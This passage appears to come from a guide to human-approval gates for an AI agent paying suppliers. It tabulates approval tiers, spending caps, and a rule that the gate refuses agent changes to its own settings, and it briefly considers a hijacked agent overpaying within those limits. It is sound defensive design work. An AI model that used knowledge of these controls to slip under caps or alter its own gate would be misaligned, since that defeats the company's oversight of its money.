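How often an agent should ask depends largely on the volume of requests and on whether the company can undo a mistake. Money sent to a new account may be gone for good, so the agent should ask first, however busy the manager is. A small payment to a supplier the company has used for years is usually recoverable, so a spending cap is enough. Firm limits should also apply to actions that people approve, so that one mistake by a tired approver can't empty the account.

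### Tiers for the supplier payments

The company in the running example could divide its 40 actions a day as follows. The amounts are illustrative, and a company should base its own on what it can afford to lose.

| Proposed action | Per day | What the gate does | Requests to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment up to 1,000 euros to an account paid before, with a matching invoice | 24 | Uses a standing permission for that account, for at most ten payments a month | 0 |
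| Payment from 1,000 to 20,000 euros to an account paid before | 9 | Collects the payments for one afternoon batch and shows every amount and account number | 1 |
| Payment above 20,000 euros, or first payment to an account | 2 | Shows a separate card for each payment | 2 |
| Change to a supplier's account number | 1 | Waits for a phone call to the supplier and a second person's approval | 1 |
| Change to a test system | 3 | Asks an automated reviewer, and a person only if the reviewer objects | 0 |
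| Change to a live system | 1 | Shows an engineer a preview of the effects | 1 |
| Change to the gate's own settings | 0 | Refuses any proposal from an agent | 0 |

People receive five requests instead of 40, but they still examine 13 actions because one request is a batch of nine payments. At 33.2 seconds per action, this takes about seven minutes, a third of the time for all 40. Standing permissions add about one request a day if the company has 60 regular suppliers and renews each supplier's permission every three months.

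Payments without a separate approval also share a limit of 10,000 euros in any 24 hours and 40,000 in any seven days. Beyond that, the gate requires approval for every payment. A hijacked agent could still overpay suppliers within these limits, but it couldn't send money to an account the company had never approved.

The 48,200 euro payment gets its own card because of its size and the new account, so neither a standing permission nor the afternoon batch can cover it.
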